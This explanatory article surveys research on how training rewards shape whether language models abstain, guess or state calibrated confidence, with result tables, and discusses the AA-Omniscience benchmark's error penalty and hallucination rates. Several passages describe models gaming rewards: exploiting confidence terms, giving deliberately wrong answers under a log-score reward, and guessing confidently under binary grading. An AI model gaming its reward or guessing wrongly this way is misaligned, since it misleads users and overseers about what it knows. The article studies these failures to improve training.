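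Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained the same models with two different rewards. The binary reward was 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The three-level reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 50 percent. The table shows averages over four sets of questions that the models had to answer from memory.

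| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| | Binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| | Three-level reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| | Binary reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| | Three-level reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

This is direct evidence that a reward of this form can remove abstention, since the data and the training method were otherwise the same. The method, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If a group contains only abstentions and wrong answers, they all get the same binary reward, so the model learns nothing from it. If the group also contains a right answer, training makes that answer more likely and the rest less likely. Making right answers more likely probably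 also makes the model more inclined to answer in general instead of abstaining, which produces wrong answers on other questions.

Binary reward can make a model both more accurate and less error-prone if the model was already answering almost everything. In *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), it again reduced abstention to zero, but its effect on errors depended on how much each model had abstained before. On Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people typed into a search engine, Llama's wrong answers fell from 55.3 to 43.7 percent, as its abstentions fell by 6 points and its right answers rose by 17.6. Qwen's abstentions fell by 32.5 points but its right answers rose by only 14, so its wrong answers increased from 44.5 to 63.0 percent.

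### When abstaining pays too well

Rewarding abstention can also make models abstain too much. Gao and colleagues found that early in training with the three-level reward, models often abstained more and more, in some cases until they abstained on every question. All the answers in a group then got the same reward, so learning stopped.

They trace this to questions on which the model produces only wrong answers and abstentions. Such questions produced by far the most common type of mixed group that teaches a model when to abstain. GRPO also divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation, so the size of the penalty has no effect in these groups. If a group has equal numbers of wrong answers and abstentions, every abstention counts as +1 and every wrong answer as −1, whether the penalty for an error is 0.01 points or 9. A test designer can use the formula $t/(1-t)$ to set the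 penalty for a threshold $t$, but training a model this way with that penalty needn't give it that threshold.

Gao and colleagues instead make the reward depend on whether the model seems able to answer. If at least one answer in the group is right, they penalize abstentions as heavily as errors. If none is right, they reward abstention. They also begin with a stage in which part of the data uses the binary reward, so that the model first learns to produce the answers it can. The results for Llama on Natural Questions were:

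| Training | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −16.6 |
| Binary reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% | 12.6 |
| Three-level reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 |
| Gao and colleagues' reward | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 |

Their method does best when scoring deducts one point for an error, but its accuracy is 13.6 percentage points below that of the model trained with the binary reward. A developer who compared these models on accuracy alone would choose the one that never abstains. Another weakness of the method is that one lucky guess is enough to make the training penalize every abstention on that question.

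*To Answer or to Abstain*, a 2026 paper on models that search for information, varies the reward for abstaining. It first estimates the probability $p$ that the model can answer each question, then sets the base reward for abstaining to $1-p$. Since answering earns $p$ on average, this favors answering when $p$ is above one half. A fixed reward of 0.5 would give the same threshold, but the difference in expected reward between answering and abstaining would be half as large. The method also adjusts the base reward during training if the model abstains too often or too rarely.

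*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) goes further and gives a statement of uncertainty the same reward as a right answer. A model could earn the full reward by never answering, yet the trained model abstained on only 55.2 percent of the questions in PopQA, a test of facts about both well-known and obscure subjects. On the questions it did attempt, its accuracy rose from 22.3 to 40.2 percent. The paper argues that the easiest way to earn more reward with little change in behavior is to keep the confident answers and replace the doubtful ones with statements of uncertainty. If the model had attempted every question before this training, its share of right answers over the whole test fell from 22.3 to about 18 percent, and its share of wrong answers from 78 to about 27 percent.

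When a model is rewarded for abstaining, the accuracy it loses seems to depend on its size as well as on the reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

### Rewarding an honest estimate

A model that abstains has to apply some threshold, and the user may want a different one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid choosing a threshold by training a model to give an answer together with a number $q$ for its confidence. The reward is

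$$R = c - (q - c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts.

If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is highest when $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. A model with a 30 percent chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.09 if it states 30 percent and −0.4 if it states 100 percent. Because $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also gets a higher average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right, so rewarding honest confidence doesn't interfere with rewarding accuracy.

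This doesn't work for every measure of forecasts. If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, an honest answer with a 50 percent chance of being right earns $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0. The deliberately wrong answer scores better than any honest answer with less than about a 65 percent chance of being right, so such a reward would teach a model to give up on hard questions. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports a similar effect in training, where models with poorly designed rewards exploited the confidence term and lost accuracy mainly on the harder questions.

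Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on new tasks | Calibration error on new tasks |
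|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the binary reward, accuracy and calibration error add up to 1 on the training task and almost exactly 1 on the new tasks, so the model's stated confidence must have been nearly 100% on every answer. Calibration improved on the training task only because accuracy rose. On the new tasks, where accuracy barely changed, calibration got worse.

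The untrained model was already badly overconfident, and the binary reward made this worse. Damani and colleagues also asked the binary-trained model for a confidence number only in the test. The comparison still shows that accuracy can rise by more than 20 points without the model learning which of its answers to trust. The model trained with the Brier score did learn this, and its accuracy was about one point lower. Its users could ignore any answer with a confidence below a threshold they choose, although on unfamiliar tasks the numbers would still be off by about 21 points on average. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the confidence a model expresses about its reasoning.

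These experiments show that changing the form of the reward during training can change whether a model abstains. But the models had at most 8 billion parameters, and public benchmarks, unlike a training reward, affect a model only through its developers' decisions. Nobody outside the large companies can see how often a developer has rejected a more cautious model because it scored lower on accuracy.

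### A benchmark with a penalty

AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025, penalizes errors in its main score. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0, and the total runs from −100 to 100. Under this rule, answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 50 percent.

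Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that weren't right, including partial answers and abstentions. It estimates how often a model answers wrongly when it should have abstained, and is easy to mistake for the share of the model's answers that are wrong. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 20, its hallucination rate is 50 percent, though only a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong.

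The rate doesn't measure how much a model has learned. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1 percent, in MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. Kalai and colleagues had argued that recognizing its limits can be easier for a small model. For example, a model that has learned no Māori can simply decline to answer a question in Māori, while one that has learned a little has to estimate whether it has learned enough to answer.

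In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which replaced the original in October 2026, the ranking depends on the measure. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy at 68 percent, but Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54 compared with Fable's 46. From these figures and Carbon's hallucination rate of 11 percent, one can work out roughly how the models responded:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
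|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) | 68% | 22% | 10% | about 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

Fable would rank first if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half a point, and Carbon would rank first if it were more. The choice of penalty also determines whether o4-mini or GPT-5-mini looks better, but Fable and Carbon are among the strongest models available.

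Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4 percent. OpenAI's recent models guess far more often. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51 percent at maximum effort, down from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. In November the firm measured 59 percent for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. An October revision of the test had removed questions that had become too easy, so the rise may partly reflect that change.

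Google's models have changed the most. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of the 40 models tested, 53 percent, and a hallucination rate of 88 percent. It still had the best overall score, because high accuracy can make up for many wrong guesses when the penalty is 1. About a year later, two Gemini 4 models had the lowest hallucination rates on the revised test.

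One would expect this fall if developers respond to tests that penalize errors, but Google may have had other reasons to make its models more cautious. Developers could also have trained on the published tenth of the questions. Artificial Analysis found almost no sign of that, since net scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of 0.2 points across 86 models.

Benchmark incentives also can't explain the differences between companies. When AA-Omniscience launched, the three models with the lowest hallucination rates were all Anthropic's, although its competitors faced the same accuracy-based leaderboards. A year later, Google's models had the lowest rates, while GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer, rather than declining, on more than half of the questions it didn't get right. Binary grading may push every developer toward models that guess, but how far they go also depends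 on how they train their models and how much accuracy they are willing to give up.
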